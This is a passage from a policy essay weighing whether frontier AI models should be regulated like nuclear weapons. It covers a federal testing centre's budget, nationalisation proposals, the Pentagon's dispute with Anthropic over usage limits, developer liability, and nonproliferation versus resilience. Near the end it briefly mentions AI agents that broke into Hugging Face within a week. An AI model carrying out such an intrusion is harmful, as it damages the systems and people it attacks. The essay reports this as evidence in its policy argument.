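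The larger obstacle is staff. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal centre that tests AI models, recently renamed CAISSI, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials say the administration has asked its staff to report informally to the White House. If five companies each had 20 resident examiners at a cost of $300,000 a year per person (again, invented figures), the bill would be $30 million a year, three times the centre's budget. The US government could easily afford that, but it would find it harder to recruit 100 people who can follow a frontier developer's work and will accept a federal salary.

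### State ownership

The nuclear comparison does not clearly support state ownership of frontier models. Governments own their nuclear weapons, but the US government licensed private companies to do almost everything else with nuclear technology. Congress gave the government a monopoly on fissile material in 1946, then opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and allowed them to own reactor fuel from 1964.

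Ball argues against nationalising the AI companies on practical grounds. He writes that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, and that a secret government project might be unable to employ them. Taxpayers would also have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars or more for data centres that many of them already dislike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the nuclear comparison seriously but oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that an openly national race for supremacy would alarm China, which could respond with sabotage.

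Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going further than licensing, but stopping short of government ownership. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes his bill for a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. This threshold would be far harder to define than the one for hacking, because regulators would have to compare a model with people across most of what people do.

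### The Pentagon and the terms of use

A government that calls a model a weapon may conclude that it should also decide how the model is used. The Pentagon reached that conclusion early in 2026. It wanted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to the military news site Sandboxx, while Anthropic refused to allow autonomous lethal targeting or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and later did so. A federal judge found the Pentagon's measures illegal in August, but the ruling did not settle who should set such limits.

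If Claude is a weapon, the Pentagon has a strong argument. A company that makes missiles does not choose the targets. Voters can remove a government that wages war badly, but not Anthropic's management. A supplier that could restrict a weapon during a war would also have a veto that no general could accept.

The argument has less force if Claude is a commercial service, because companies routinely decline work and the Pentagon can buy from somebody else. Anthropic's two limits also differ in kind. The limit on autonomous weapons can be technical advice. A developer may know that its model is too unreliable to select targets without a person, just as a missile maker knows the range and temperatures at which its missile works and tells the customer. A government should want that advice whoever owns the weapon. The limit on surveillance is a judgement about what the state ought to do with a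 tool that may work very well. For surveillance, a restriction to "all lawful purposes" is reassuring only if Congress has kept the law up to date with what AI makes easy.

The supply-chain label makes the government's position harder to understand. It implies that the military should avoid Claude, although the dispute began because the military wanted to use it more freely. By June the administration considered newer versions too dangerous for a Canadian programmer to use. These positions are compatible only if officials thought the danger depended on who controlled the model, whereas the comparison with a bomb suggests that the model itself is dangerous.

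Treating a model as a weapon could also reduce its developer's liability, which supporters of the label may not want. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that legal protections meant for makers of traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the failure. It calls for contractors to disclose known risks, the limits of their tests and serious incidents, and to face civil penalties if they knowingly conceal a danger.

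### Non-proliferation or resilience

Ball answered "both" to the question of whether such models are weapons or products, and his policy follows from that answer. He wants developers to disclose how they handle the most serious risks, the government to pay for specialised tests, and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to check developers' claims. These modest measures would produce better information about a dangerous model but would not stop anyone from releasing it.

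Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, attacks the nuclear approach more directly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that once one developer reaches a new ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. To keep the ability scarce, governments would have to restrict a growing number of people using less and less computing power, until the controls became intolerable. Uranium enrichment has become cheaper too, but it still requires an industrial plant. Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance in a model and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", and she would use it to prepare society.

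The events of 2026 fit her account well. An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits within 20 weeks, despite chip controls and Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing was in effect an adaptation buffer organised by one company. It also shows that such a buffer is easy to waste, since most of the flaws reported in open-source projects were still unfixed in November.

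In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation is nearly impossible to enforce, and that trying would make society more fragile by leaving a few companies in control of a technology everybody needs. If one of those companies failed, or if the restricted technology leaked, nobody else would have much practice in coping. They prefer resilience, meaning many overlapping defences that limit harm and help people recover from it, such as patched software, email scanners and checks on DNA orders. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. In a guide to the essay later that year, they stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

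The argument for resilience is persuasive for most kinds of harm, including most hacking, but it depends on society having time to learn from small failures before a large one. A bank that loses money to AI-assisted fraud can improve its checks, but a city cannot learn from a nuclear explosion in the same way, so nobody proposes resilience as the main policy for nuclear bombs. Slow adoption of AI by ordinary companies also offers limited protection against a few agents acting quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from their first messages to a break-in in less than a week.

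The disagreement is therefore partly about how long each defence takes. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in four or five months. Even the first Covid vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to regulatory approval in 2020. A buffer as short as the one for hacking would have run out long before anyone was vaccinated. The case for nuclear-style control is strongest in biology, although the easiest things for an inspector to count there are orders for custom DNA rather than copies of a model.
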